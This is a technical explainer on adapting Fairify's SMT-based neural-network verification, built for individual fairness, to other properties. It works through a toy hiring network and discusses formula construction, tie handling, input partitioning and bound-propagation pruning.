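# Using Fairify's SMT-based verification method for properties other than individual fairness

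## What Fairify checks and what it would mean to reuse it

Fairify is a method, with accompanying software, for proving facts about a trained neural network. Biswas and Rajan (2022) built it to check one rule, individual fairness, which requires that two people who differ only in a protected attribute, such as race, sex or age, get the same decision. The software writes the network and the rule as one logical formula, divides the range of possible inputs into regions, and shrinks the network for each region. For each region, a general-purpose solver then looks for either a pair of people who break the rule or a proof that no such pair exists.

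Much of this procedure does not obviously depend on fairness. Biswas and Rajan cited the solver's ability to handle "arbitrary" queries as one reason for choosing it, but their experiments covered only individual fairness and two variants of it. Reusing the method would mean replacing the fairness rule with a different one and keeping the rest of the procedure.

### A lender who wants proof

Suppose a lender uses a neural network to approve or refuse loans, and wants proof that changing only an applicant's race never changes the decision. The obvious first step is to switch the recorded race in each of a set of past applications and compare the network's decisions on the two versions. A single changed decision would disprove the claim, but finding none would not prove it, because the past applications are only a tiny share of the forms that someone could fill in.

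*FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) describes a toy hiring network small enough to test completely. Its inputs are an interview score from 1 to 5, gender, and zero to five years of experience, so there are only 60 possible applicants, or 30 pairs who differ only in gender. Running all 30 pairs would show whether gender alone ever changes the label. Here it does, because with an interview score of 1 and three years of experience, a woman gets the positive label and a man the negative one.

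Real forms allow far more profiles than this. One network that Biswas and Rajan examined predicts from 13 census attributes whether a person earns more than $50,000. They divided its input space into 16,000 regions, and the one region they print as an example contains about 176 billion distinct profiles, counting only whole-number values. A program that ran a million profiles a second would need two days for that region. Fairify found a violating pair in it in about 21 seconds.

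Guiding the tests makes the search for violations more efficient but does not guarantee that none remain. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) presents *PyFair*, a tool that steers its tests along the different computation paths inside the network. It can rule out violations only if it exhausts those paths, and their number grows very rapidly as networks get larger. Aviation engineers met the same limit earlier with ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) judged in *Reluplex* that these were not enough to prove that a neural-network version contains no faulty behaviour.

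The lender might also delete race from the form. The network would then pass the check trivially, since there would be no race input to switch, but it could still discriminate. Urban, Christakis and colleagues (2019), in *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks*, point out that a credit model can use ZIP code as a stand-in for race. They address this by letting the user declare ZIP code a sensitive input. A proof of individual fairness therefore covers only the attributes that someone chose to name.

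### Networks, specifications and solvers

Fairify works on ReLU networks, which consist of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the values from the previous layer by fixed weights and adds up the products and a constant. It outputs the sum z if z is positive and zero otherwise, which is written ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The last layer produces a score, and the lender approves the loan if the score is above zero. Once we know which units are on (positive) and which are off, computing the score takes only addition and multiplication by constants. But n units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, which is about a quadrillion for 50 units.

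A specification is a precise rule about the network's behaviour, made of a condition P on inputs and a condition Q on outputs. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) says that a network f satisfies the specification if P(x) implies Q(f(x)) for every input x. A verifier searches for a counterexample, which is an input for which P holds and Q fails. For example, one of the ACAS Xu specifications says that if the other aircraft is directly ahead and moving towards this one, the network does not advise "clear of conflict".

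Fairify searches for counterexamples with an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that decides whether any choice of values makes a logical formula with arithmetic in it true. SMT-LIB, the field's shared library of benchmarks, describes the area as the study of methods for checking whether first-order formulas are satisfiable with respect to some background theory, which for ReLU networks is linear arithmetic. Fairify uses the solver Z3, whose *SMT solving* page lists three possible results: SAT means that suitable values exist, UNSAT that none do, and UNKNOWN that the solver could not tell, for instance because time ran out. Fairify's formula describes a violation, so SAT is the bad result and comes with a concrete pair of applicants as a counterexample. UNSAT is the proof that the lender wants.

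A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof when a violation exists, and complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a real counterexample. Many fast verifiers are sound but incomplete because they replace the network's exact outputs with a wider range that is easier to compute. If everything in that range satisfies the rule, so does the network. Otherwise, the verifier may report a false alarm, and *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how to check for one by running the network on the alleged counterexample. A solver that works on an exact formula avoids false alarms but is slower, so in practice it may run out of time and return UNKNOWN. *Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) notes that a sound proof is sufficient for fairness but not necessary, so a network that fails to get one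 may still be fair.

### Individual fairness and its two variants

The general idea is older than Fairify. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) proposed that a classifier should treat any two individuals alike if they are similar with respect to the task, and left the measure of similarity to be chosen for each task. Fairify's Definition 1 uses the narrowest measure. Write A for the set of attributes, P for the protected ones among them (from here on P has this meaning), and M(x) for the decision on applicant x. The model M is individually fair if the input domain contains no pair (x, x′) such that

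1. xᵢ = x′ᵢ for every attribute i in A that is not in P,
2. xⱼ ≠ x′ⱼ for at least one attribute j in P, and
3. M(x) ≠ M(x′).

Conditions 1 and 2 restrict the inputs, and condition 3 describes the forbidden outcome. The definition does not require either decision to be correct, so a network that refuses everyone satisfies it.

Definition 2, ε-fairness, loosens condition 1 to |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ εᵢ. For example, two applicants can count as similar even if their ages differ by up to five years. This makes the rule as a whole stricter because it applies to more pairs, and every model that satisfies Definition 2 also satisfies Definition 1. Biswas and Rajan call Definition 2 a relaxation, which is true only of the condition on the inputs.

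The rule is much stricter than it looks. Suppose a network would refuse an applicant at age 29 but approve her at 30, and consider an otherwise identical 29-year-old of another race. If the network approves this second applicant, she and the refused 29-year-old form a violating pair. If it refuses her, she and the approved 30-year-old do. Either way the rule is violated, so a network can satisfy it over the whole input space only if its decisions ignore age. If the tolerance were on income instead of age, the rule would forbid the lender to consider income.

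The problem arises because a yes-or-no decision has a boundary, and some similar applicants will always be on opposite sides of it. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) counts a pair as a violation only if the network is highly confident about at least one of the two. *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks* (Benussi, Patane and colleagues, 2022) compares scores instead of decisions and requires that similar people's scores differ by no more than a tolerance δ. Either version lets the lender keep using income.

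Definition 3, targeted fairness, applies the same rule to a smaller population. In Biswas and Rajan's example, a developer asks whether a network is fair in giving loans to people with at least a high-school education who work more than 50 hours a week in sales. They describe a target as a set of "arbitrary linear constraints", but their definition allows only a lower and an upper limit for each attribute. It therefore excludes a linear condition such as "debt below half of income", which an SMT solver would accept.

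### Local, global and relational rules

Most research on verifying networks has dealt with a different rule, local robustness, which requires that small changes to one given input x₀ do not alter the decision. In symbols, M(x′) = M(x₀) for every x′ within distance δ of x₀. Proving this for one applicant does not prove it for another, whereas a global rule covers the whole input space.

Whether a rule is relational doesn't depend on how much of the input space it covers. Relational properties, also called hyperproperties, compare two or more runs of the network. The ACAS Xu rule about an aircraft straight ahead can cover a large part of the input space, but it is a single-run property because an engineer can check any instance of it by running the network once and looking at the output. Individual fairness is relational because a violation is a difference between two decisions, so looking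 at the decision for one applicant can't reveal it.

Local robustness compares M(x′) with M(x₀), but x₀ is known in advance, so M(x₀) is a constant and only x′ varies. In individual fairness, both x and x′ range over the whole domain, which doubles the number of unknowns and requires the formula to contain the network twice.

The lender cannot take a robustness verifier and widen the neighbourhood until it covers everyone, for the same reason. Kim and colleagues explain that the verifier would then try to prove that all applicants receive the same decision, which is false for any useful network. Individual fairness is a hard first case for a verification method because it is both global and relational, and a rule that is only one of the two may be easier to verify.

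### Verification before Fairify

Katz and colleagues brought SMT solving to networks of practical interest in 2017. Their solver, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, the standard procedure for systems of linear inequalities, to handle ReLU units directly, and it splits a unit into "on" and "off" cases only when necessary. They proved several single-run rules on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, each with 300 ReLU units. They also tested existing solvers on eight simple single-run queries about these networks, allowing four hours per query. Reluplex solved all eight, but Z3, which Fairify later adopted, solved none. This result largely explains why Fairify shrinks the network before it calls Z3.

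Verification of individual fairness began with simpler models. *Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models* (John, Vijaykeerthy and Saha, 2020) presents verifiers for linear classifiers and kernel classifiers, which produce curved boundaries by comparing an input with stored examples. Its fairness definition gives each group of attributes its own tolerance. Fairify's Definition 1 is the special case with zero tolerance for ordinary attributes and unlimited tolerance for protected ones.

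Urban and colleagues had already developed Libra for neural networks. It uses abstract interpretation, which computes with sets of inputs instead of single values. On a small credit-approval network with age as the sensitive input, Libra proved part of the input space fair, found bias in 21 per cent of it and left a quarter unexamined because of its limited analysis budget. Biswas and Rajan objected that Libra returns no concrete counterexamples and cannot handle a rule such as ε-fairness.

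Two further methods appeared in May 2022, seven months before Fairify. Benussi and colleagues computed fairness guarantees by mixed-integer programming, a form of optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers. Khedr and Shoukry (2022), in *CertiFair*, joined two copies of a network into one and gave the result to an existing verifier, which made their method sound and complete for ReLU networks. In their list of contributions, Biswas and Rajan claim to be the first to verify individual fairness in already trained networks with an SMT-based technique. In their conclusion, they claim more broadly that verifying individual fairness and its relaxations on real-world networks "has not been tackled before". The narrower claim is more defensible. Kim and colleagues overlooked both May 2022 papers when they later stated that Fairify was the only existing technique for certifying the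 individual fairness of a neural network.

Network verification as a whole has had an annual competition since 2020, as Cordeiro and colleagues note. The seventh round used standard formats for networks and specifications, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Verification of relational rules has had less attention, and Fukuda and colleagues still call it "much underexplored" in 2026.

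### Three questions for any other rule

The first question in replacing fairness with another property is whether that property can be written as a condition on inputs and a condition on outputs. A few equations can express "differs only in race", but "recognises every pedestrian" can't be written this way because nobody has a formula for the arrays of pixels that show a pedestrian. Even a property that is easy to write may cover unrealistic inputs. In the census example, the violating pair that Fairify found consists of two 89-year-olds who each work 59 hours a week, and it is doubtful that the network will ever be used on such people. Cordeiro and colleagues observe that the inputs a network will receive in use usually have no precise mathematical definition, so specifications have to approximate them.

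A verifier must also be able to decide the rule for models of useful size. Katz and colleagues showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential running time in the worst case. Fairify was tested on 25 networks with between 10 and 318 neurons, and Zhang and Sun point out that it proved none of them fair over the whole input space. Proving a violation is easier than proving there are none, because one pair of inputs that breaks the rule is enough, and the same may well be true of a new rule.

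The proof may not hold for the deployed system. A verifier examines a mathematical description of the network, often with exact real numbers, while the running program rounds its arithmetic. The lender's system also includes code that turns the application form into numbers and code that turns the score into a letter to the applicant. If the code that processes the form fills in a missing income differently for different groups, two applicants who gave the same answers reach the network as different inputs, and the proof does not apply to them.

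## Writing the network and the rule as one formula

Fairify gives its solver a conjunction, which is a list of conditions (conjuncts) that must all hold at once. This way of building a formula is not specific to fairness. *MUC-G4* (2025), which deals with compressed networks, starts from an arbitrary network and specification. It introduces variables for every neuron's input and output, adds constraints that link them, and ends with the negation of the output condition Q.

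The toy hiring network from Kim and colleagues is small enough to write out in full. It has two hidden units and one score:

- h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1.2x₃)
- h₂ = ReLU(−0.2x₁ + 0.7x₂ + 0.4x₃)
- y = 0.2h₁ − h₂

Here x₁ is the interview score, x₂ is gender (0 for a woman, 1 for a man) and x₃ is years of experience. The employer accepts an applicant if y is above 0. Being a man adds 0.5 to the sum inside h₁ and 0.7 to the sum inside h₂. When both units are on, the first raises y by 0.1 and the second lowers it by 0.7, so a man scores 0.6 less than an otherwise identical woman.

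### The two applicants

The unknowns are two applicants, x = (x₁, x₂, x₃) and x′ = (x₁′, x₂′, x₃′). The first conjuncts restrict both to the input domain, so the solver cannot return an applicant with, for example, an interview score of −40. Biswas and Rajan take these limits from the training data. In their census example, weekly working hours run from 1 to 100, and a proof does not cover anyone outside that range. For targeted fairness (Definition 3), they use narrower limits.

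The next conjuncts express Definition 1. The two applicants have the same unprotected attributes, so x₁ = x₁′ and x₃ = x₃′, but different protected attributes, so x₂ ≠ x₂′. The formula stays linear with the tolerances of ε-fairness, because |xᵢ − xᵢ′| ≤ εᵢ is equivalent to two linear inequalities.

The condition x₂ ≠ x₂′ is redundant under Definition 1. If the applicants had identical attributes, the network would give them the same score, and the last part of the formula, which requires different decisions, would fail. The condition is necessary under ε-fairness, because without it two women with slightly different experience could count as a violation of a rule about gender.

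### Two copies of the network

The formula also has to connect each applicant to a score. The solver does not run the network. It works with an equation for every unit and looks for values that satisfy all the equations together. For the first hidden unit, with z₁ standing for the weighted sum, the conjuncts are

z₁ = 2x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1.2x₃, and
(z₁ > 0 and h₁ = z₁) or (z₁ ≤ 0 and h₁ = 0).

The "or" separates two cases, one where the unit is on and one where it is off, and each case contains only linear conditions. In *stupid z3py tricks strikes back verifying a keras neural network*, Zucker writes the same split for Z3 as one expression, `If(y >= 0, y, RealVal(0))`. Wurm (2026) points out in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that the formula grows only in proportion to the size of the network. The conditions stay linear because the weights are constants. If the rule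 concerned faults in the stored weights, the weights would be unknowns too, and the formula would have to multiply one unknown by another.

The formula for individual fairness includes these conjuncts twice, once for x and once for x′, with the same weights but separate variables. Each copy needs its own case splits because the same unit can be off for one applicant and on for the other. For example, for applicants with an interview score of 1 and no experience, the sum inside h₂ is −0.2 for a woman and 0.5 for a man. With n hidden units in each copy, the pair has up to 2²ⁿ on/off combinations, which is 16 for the hiring network, compared with 4 for a single copy.

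*Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* describes a more compact way to write the pair. Its dual network takes the unprotected attributes once and the protected ones twice. For the hiring network, the inputs are x₂, x₁, x₃ and x₂′, and the first layer has these weights:

| Weighted sum | x₂ | x₁ | x₃ | x₂′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 0.5 | 2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| z₂ | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
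| z₁′ | 0 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| z₂′ | 0 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Later layers keep the two halves separate, and a final node outputs 1 if the two decisions differ. The original network has a violating pair exactly when some valid input makes the dual network output 1. The formula no longer needs the equalities on x₁ and x₃ because the two applicants share those variables. Under ε-fairness, the applicants cannot share them, because their unprotected attributes may also differ.

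Merging the copies also lets more tools handle the query. Biswas and Rajan tried to run their fairness queries on existing verifiers through DNNV, a common interface to several of them, but those verifiers accept only queries with a single network input. A merged network has a single input, so Kim and colleagues could run α-β-CROWN, a leading robustness verifier, on one, and it found counterexamples in seconds.

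### Replacing the sigmoid with a test on the sign

A network that makes a yes-or-no decision often ends in a sigmoid, Sig(y) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʸ), which turns the raw score y into a probability. The exponential function is not part of linear arithmetic, so Biswas and Rajan remove it by computing a weakest precondition. In program verification, this is the least restrictive condition on the values before a program step that guarantees a given condition on the result.

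The sigmoid rises steadily with y and equals ½ at y = 0. A probability above ½ is therefore the same thing as a score above 0, and the formula needs only the sign of y. Biswas and Rajan write the violation as

(y < 0 and y′ > 0) or (y > 0 and y′ < 0).

They present this as equivalent to Sig(y) ≠ Sig(y′), which is not quite right. The two probabilities differ whenever the two scores differ, even if the employer accepts both applicants. The rule forbids only two probabilities on opposite sides of ½.

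This step works for any rule about decisions. If the employer accepted only probabilities above 0.7, the test would become y > ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The step also works for some models that are not neural networks. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2025) uses an SMT formula to search for violating pairs in models that combine many decision trees. In its loan example, three trees give an applicant 0.85, 0.70 and 0.72, which add up to 2.27. The sigmoid turns this sum into a probability of about 0.91, but comparing 2.27 with 0 is enough to know the decision. The paper's condition on the pair is close to Fairify's, but the part of the formula that describes the model is completely different.

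The step does not work for a rule that compares the probabilities themselves, such as "the two probabilities differ by at most 0.1", because such a rule cannot be written exactly as linear conditions on y and y′. A developer would have to state the rule in terms of raw scores or approximate the sigmoid.

### The full query and its answers

For the hiring network, the complete formula is as follows. Its last line uses the employer's exact rule instead of Fairify's version.

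```
Limits:        1 ≤ x₁, x₁′ ≤ 5    0 ≤ x₂, x₂′ ≤ 1    0 ≤ x₃, x₃′ ≤ 5
               (all whole numbers)
Same:          x₁ = x₁′    x₃ = x₃′
Different:     x₂ ≠ x₂′
First copy:    z₁ = 2x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1.2x₃
               z₂ = −0.2x₁ + 0.7x₂ + 0.4x₃
               (z₁ > 0 and h₁ = z₁) or (z₁ ≤ 0 and h₁ = 0)
               (z₂ > 0 and h₂ = z₂) or (z₂ ≤ 0 and h₂ = 0)
               y = 0.2h₁ − h₂
Second copy:   the same five lines with x′, z′, h′ and y′
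Violation:     (y > 0 and y′ ≤ 0) or (y ≤ 0 and y′ > 0)
```

The answer is SAT over the whole domain. One solution is the pair that Kim and colleagues give, (1, 0, 3) and (1, 1, 3). For the woman, h₁ is 5.6 and h₂ is 1.0, so she scores 1.12 − 1.0 = 0.12 and the network accepts her. For the man, h₁ is 6.1 and h₂ is 1.7, so he scores 1.22 − 1.7 = −0.48 and the network refuses him.

If the limits on the interview score change to 4 and 5, the answer is UNSAT. The sum inside h₁ is always positive, so only h₂ needs a case split. A woman scores 0.4x₁ + 0.24x₃ if h₂ is off and 0.6x₁ − 0.16x₃ if it is on, and both are at least 1.6 within the limits. A man scores 0.4x₁ + 0.24x₃ + 0.1 or 0.6x₁ − 0.16x₃ − 0.6, and both are at least 1.0. Every score is therefore positive, so the network accepts everyone and the last line of the formula cannot hold. Kim and colleagues reach the same conclusion without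 a solver by computing an interval that must contain every score. Their lower bound for women is 1.49, which is slightly below the true minimum of 1.6 but still above 0.

### Scores of exactly zero

Checking all 30 pairs by hand shows that the network accepts the woman and refuses the man in six of them. Four have an interview score of 1 and zero to three years of experience, and two have an interview score of 2 and four or five years. Fairify's output condition covers five of the six. It misses the pair (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). The woman scores 0.4, while the man's hidden units are 2.5 and 0.5, so his score is 0.2 × 2.5 − 0.5 = 0. The employer refuses him because his score is not above 0, but Fairify's condition requires one of the scores to be strictly below 0.

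Over the whole domain this makes no difference, because the other five pairs are enough for SAT. It matters when the solver examines a small region. The region with x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 0 contains only this pair, which is a violation, but Fairify's condition would produce UNSAT there and the verifier would wrongly report the region as fair. The verifier would therefore be unsound even though the solver made no mistake.

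For networks with two outputs, y₀ and y₁, the larger output decides the class, and Biswas and Rajan use a different condition:

(if y₀ > y₁ then y₀′ < y₁′) and (if y₀ < y₁ then y₀′ > y₁′).

This condition errs in the opposite direction. When the first applicant's outputs are equal, neither "if" applies, and the condition is true whatever the second applicant's outputs are. The solver can then report two people who receive the same decision as a violation. A developer can catch this false alarm by running the network on the pair, but has no such simple check for a violation that the formula leaves out.

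Other authors treat ties differently. Wurm assigns a tie to the class with the lowest index, so every input has exactly one class. Kim and colleagues declare a region fair only if the computed scores are all strictly positive or all strictly negative, so the problematic pair would leave its region undecided, which is safe. Zhao and colleagues assign ties to the negative class in their text, but their formula for the classifier gives ties a third value, 0, which matches neither class.

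Exact ties are probably rare in trained networks, whose weights have many decimal places. But if every unit in the last hidden layer is off across a whole region, the score there equals the output unit's constant term, and if that constant is 0, everyone in the region is tied.

### One protected attribute or all of them

Fairify's printed formula also differs from Definition 1 in its condition on protected attributes. The definition requires the two inputs to differ in at least one protected attribute, whereas the formula requires them to differ in every one (xₖ ≠ xₖ′ for all k in P). The two conditions are equivalent when there is only one protected attribute, as in the runs behind Biswas and Rajan's main printed results, which each use age, sex or race.

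With two protected attributes, the printed formula can miss violations. Suppose a dataset records two races and two sexes, and a network accepts white women and Black men but rejects white men and Black women. Changing only an applicant's race or only their sex always reverses the decision, but the solver returns UNSAT because any two otherwise identical applicants who differ in both get the same decision.

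The error has less effect when an attribute has more values. With three races A, B and C, a woman of race A and a woman of race B both differ in race and sex from a man of race C. If the formula has no solution, each woman gets the same decision as he does, so both women get the same decision. By the same reasoning, a longer chain (woman of race A, man of race B, woman of race C, man of race A) shows that a woman and a man of the same race get the same decision. Over the full domain, the printed condition can therefore miss a violation entirely only if at least two protected attributes have just two values each.

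The problem recurs with targeted queries. If a developer protects race and sex but restricts the query to women, no two applicants in the target can differ in sex, so the formula is unsatisfiable for any network, even one that discriminates heavily by race. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* and Zhao and colleagues avoid this by joining the differences with "or", as Definition 1 requires.

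In the version published at ICSE 2023, Biswas and Rajan also put an implication arrow before the output condition, where a satisfiability query needs "and". An implication is true whenever its premise is false, and two identical applicants would make this premise false, so a solver given the printed formula would return SAT for every network. Fairify's code evidently uses a different formula, since it returned UNSAT for 199 of the 201 regions of one credit network.

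### Whole numbers, real numbers and other details of the data

The printed formula does not specify whether the inputs are whole numbers or reals, but the worked example suggests whole numbers. The counterexample contains only whole numbers, and the region covers working hours from 51 to 60 out of a range that starts at 1. If hours could be fractional, blocks such as 1 to 10 and 11 to 20 would leave the values between 10 and 11 out of the proof.

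If the data are whole numbers and the formula allows all reals, an UNSAT result is still a proof, because the reals include the whole numbers. A SAT result is less reliable, because the counterexample may use values that cannot occur in the data. In the hiring network, the solver could compare the accepted woman at (1, 0, 3) with an applicant of gender 0.5, who would score −0.18. Allowing only whole numbers when the real data are fractional is a more serious mistake, because an UNSAT result then does not rule out violations at fractional values.

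*Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* lists further conditions the formula needs. If the data represent a category as several yes-or-no columns, exactly one must be 1. If the developer rescales the features before training, the limits must be rescaled in the same way. Some datasets also need conditions that connect attributes. For example, the census data record education as both a category and a number, and separate limits on each attribute would let the solver combine any category with any number.

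A developer can also make mistakes when copying the network into the formula. The extracted weight matrices were transposed, which Zucker discovered only because the layers had different sizes and Python reported a mismatch. If the layers had been the same size, the mistake would have produced a valid formula about a different network.

Biswas and Rajan print a counterexample that they describe as two people who differ in race, but the two lists of 13 values differ only in the ninth place. In the census dataset's usual column order, which the other values fit, the ninth attribute is sex. This may be only a printing error. Running the network on the pair would not reveal the mismatch, so a developer should also check each counterexample against the rule itself.

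### Which conjuncts belong to fairness

Zhang and Sun describe the verification of individual fairness as a general reachability problem, with one condition on the input and another on the output. The formula supports this description, since only three of its conjuncts mention fairness:

| Conjunct | Specific to fairness? | For another rule |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the inputs | No | Keep, or narrow to the inputs that the rule covers |
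| Equal unprotected attributes | Yes | Replace with the new input condition |
| Different protected attributes | Yes | Replace with the new input condition |
| First copy of the network | No | Keep |
| Second copy of the network | No | Keep only if the rule is relational |
| Different decisions | Yes | Replace with the negation of the new output condition |

The sign test only defines what counts as acceptance, so it is not specific to fairness either. To check that the employer never refuses anyone with the top interview score, a developer would delete the second copy, set x₁ = 5 and replace the last line with y ≤ 0. To check that a better interview score never turns an acceptance into a refusal, the developer would keep both copies, require x₁ ≤ x₁′ and equal values for the other attributes, and define the violation as y > 0 and y′ ≤ 0. Wurm proves that for ReLU networks, checking monotonicity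 rules of this kind or counterfactual fairness, which is closely related to individual fairness, has the same worst-case complexity as checking that a network's outputs stay within given limits.

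## Cutting up the input space and shrinking the network

Z3 easily solves the hiring network's formula, but larger networks are too hard for it. Biswas and Rajan ran it on the complete formula for each of their 25 networks, allowing 30 hours per network, and it reached an answer for only one. Fairify therefore cuts the input space into regions and deletes the units that can never switch on within each region. If the solver still runs out of time, Fairify also deletes units that stayed off in a simulation.

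Deleting units that can never switch on works for almost any rule about a network's outputs. Cutting up the input space is safe only if the cuts suit the rule. Deleting units because they stayed off in a simulation changes the network, so the proof applies to the changed network rather than the original.

### Cutting by attribute size

Fairify's Algorithm 1 divides the input space using one setting, MS, the maximum size of an attribute. It leaves an attribute with at most MS values whole and divides a larger one, with limits lb and ub, into ⌈(ub − lb)/MS⌉ blocks. Each combination of one block per attribute is a region. For the census networks, Biswas and Rajan set MS to 10, so weekly working hours from 1 to 100 become ten blocks, while race, with five values, stays whole. Their total of 16,000 regions is consistent with ten blocks each for age and hours, five for native country and two for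 each of five other attributes (10 × 10 × 5 × 2⁵). Fairify then shuffles the regions so that a run that reaches its time limit has still examined different parts of the input space.

Cutting each additional attribute multiplies the number of regions, so the method suits tables with a dozen or two columns. A 28-by-28-pixel image has 784 inputs, and cutting each in half would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ regions. MS also assumes attributes measured in whole units. If a developer rescales age to lie between 0 and 1 before training, its range is far below 10, so Algorithm 1 would never cut it.

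The printed algorithm doesn't work if implemented literally. Its loop sets the upper end of a block to the lower end plus MS but never moves the lower end, so it would add the same block forever. It also leaves an empty list of blocks for any attribute that stays whole, and combining an empty list with the others yields no regions. A program that then tested whether every region is UNSAT would return yes without checking anything. The actual software evidently works differently, since the regions it produced include whole attributes.

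When inputs can take fractional values, the gaps between whole-number blocks leave out about a tenth of the range of each attribute cut this way. With eight such attributes, the regions would cover only 0.9⁸, or about 43 per cent, of the input space by volume. A developer with real-valued inputs needs blocks that share their edges, such as 0 to 10 and 10 to 20.

### Keeping both members of a pair together

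Any set of regions that covers the input space is enough to check a single-run rule. For a relational rule, every pair of inputs that the rule compares must also lie together in at least one region, or the solver never checks that pair.

Under Definition 1, the two applicants have the same unprotected attributes, so a cut along one of these never separates them, but a cut along a protected attribute can. Suppose age is protected and a network refuses everyone under 30 and approves everyone else. If age is cut into blocks of 20 to 29, 30 to 39 and so on, all applicants in a region receive the same decision. The solver returns UNSAT for every region, and the developer wrongly concludes that age has no influence, even though the network decides by age alone.

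Algorithm 1 prevents this only in part. It doesn't split attributes that the query relaxes with a tolerance, as in ε-fairness, but it has no such exemption for protected attributes. The main published results avoid the problem because their protected attributes have few values. Race has five and sex has two, and Kim and colleagues note that Fairify supplies age for the bank and credit data as a two-valued attribute. A developer who wants to protect age in years should add the exemption, unless the software already contains a check that the paper doesn't show.

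Leaving an attribute whole makes the regions larger, which weakens the pruning that follows. If the query relaxes every attribute, Algorithm 1 makes no cuts. To avoid this, a relaxed attribute can be split into overlapping blocks. With a tolerance of five years on age, every pair whose ages differ by five years or less falls within at least one of the blocks 20 to 35, 30 to 45 and 40 to 55.

For a single protected attribute, neighbouring blocks need to share only one value, even though the two applicants may differ in that attribute by any amount. Suppose the solver returns UNSAT for ages 20 to 30 and for ages 30 to 40. With the other attributes fixed, the decision is then the same at every age within each block. Both blocks include age 30, so the decision is the same from 20 to 40. This reasoning also works for a monotonicity rule, such as "more income never turns an approval into a refusal",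 but not for "the two scores differ by at most 0.1", because differences of 0.1 in several blocks can add up to more than 0.1.

The most general solution gives the two inputs separate limits, so that x and x′ can come from different blocks. This is safe for any relational rule, but an attribute with ten blocks then produces 100 combinations instead of ten.

| Rule | Attributes that a developer can safely cut |
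|---|---|
| Any single-run rule | All of them |
| Individual fairness | Unprotected ones; a protected one if neighbouring blocks share a value |
| ε-fairness | Unprotected ones with zero tolerance; others if the blocks overlap by at least the tolerance |
| Monotonicity in one attribute | All the others; that attribute too if neighbouring blocks share a value |

### Combining the regional results

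If the solver returns SAT for any region, the rule fails for the full input space, because the pair that breaks it in that region also belongs to the full space. Proving the rule for the full space requires UNSAT in every region, and the regions must leave no gaps. If no region is SAT but the solver returned UNKNOWN for at least one, or never reached it, the rule remains undecided. This reasoning applies to any specification that forbids something for every input or every pair, but not to a rule about aggregates, such as equal approval rates for men and women, because a difference in one region can cancel out a difference in another.

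An UNSAT result for a region proves that the rule holds for everyone in that region, even if it fails elsewhere. A SAT result shows only that the region contains at least one violating pair, because Fairify stops at the first one it finds and leaves the rest of the region unexamined. On one credit network, Kim and colleagues found that Fairify reported 194 SAT regions, none of which was unfair throughout. Its evidence of unfairness was 194 counterexamples in an input domain of more than 435 trillion individuals.

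Biswas and Rajan suggest that developers use the regional results to locate and repair a network's defects. The UNSAT regions can serve this purpose, but the SAT regions are a poor guide because dividing the input space into larger blocks would make more of it SAT without any change in the network.

### Deleting units that cannot switch on

Cutting up the input space helps the solver because each region has narrower limits on the inputs, which Algorithm 2 uses to simplify the network for that region. When Biswas and Rajan ran Z3 on the separate regions with the full network, they got the same results as without the cuts.

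Algorithm 2 relies on bound propagation, which means computing, layer by layer, limits that every unit's value must respect over the region. Take a unit v that receives values u₁, u₂, … with weights w₁, w₂, … and adds a constant b. Its weighted sum has the limits

UB(v) = Σ wⱼ·UB(uⱼ) over positive weights + Σ wⱼ·LB(uⱼ) over negative weights + b

LB(v) = Σ wⱼ·LB(uⱼ) over positive weights + Σ wⱼ·UB(uⱼ) over negative weights + b

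The sum is largest when every value with a positive weight is at its upper limit and every value with a negative weight is at its lower limit. If UB(v) is zero or less, the unit outputs zero for every input in the region, and Fairify deletes it. If LB(v) is above zero, the unit is always on, and Fairify replaces its ReLU with the weighted sum. In both cases, the solver has one fewer case split in each copy of the network.

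In the hiring network, take the region with interview scores 4 and 5, no experience and both genders. The second hidden unit has the sum −0.2x₁ + 0.7x₂ + 0.4x₃, so

UB = −0.2 × 4 + 0.7 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = −0.1

and Fairify can delete the unit. The first hidden unit has the sum 2x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1.2x₃, whose lower limit is 2 × 4 = 8, so it is always on. What remains of the network is y = 0.2(2x₁ + 0.5x₂), or 0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂. The two-copy formula started with 16 on/off combinations and now has one. The lowest possible score is 1.6, so the answer is UNSAT.

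If the region includes all applicants with zero to five years of experience, the same unit can't be pruned, because the unit's upper limit rises to 1.9. This is why Fairify cuts up the input space before pruning. Across the 25 networks in the main experiment, this kind of pruning removed an average of 11 to 96 per cent of the units, depending on the network. These figures exclude units that are always on, which also save the solver a case split.

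An implementer has to set negative limits on a weighted sum to zero before using them in the next layer, a step the printed pseudocode does not show. This is necessary because the formulas need the previous layer's outputs. Suppose a unit's sum lies between −3 and −1, so it outputs 0, and the next unit adds 0.5 to that output, giving 0.5. If the program used −3 to −1 as the range of the output, it would treat the next unit as always negative and wrongly delete it.

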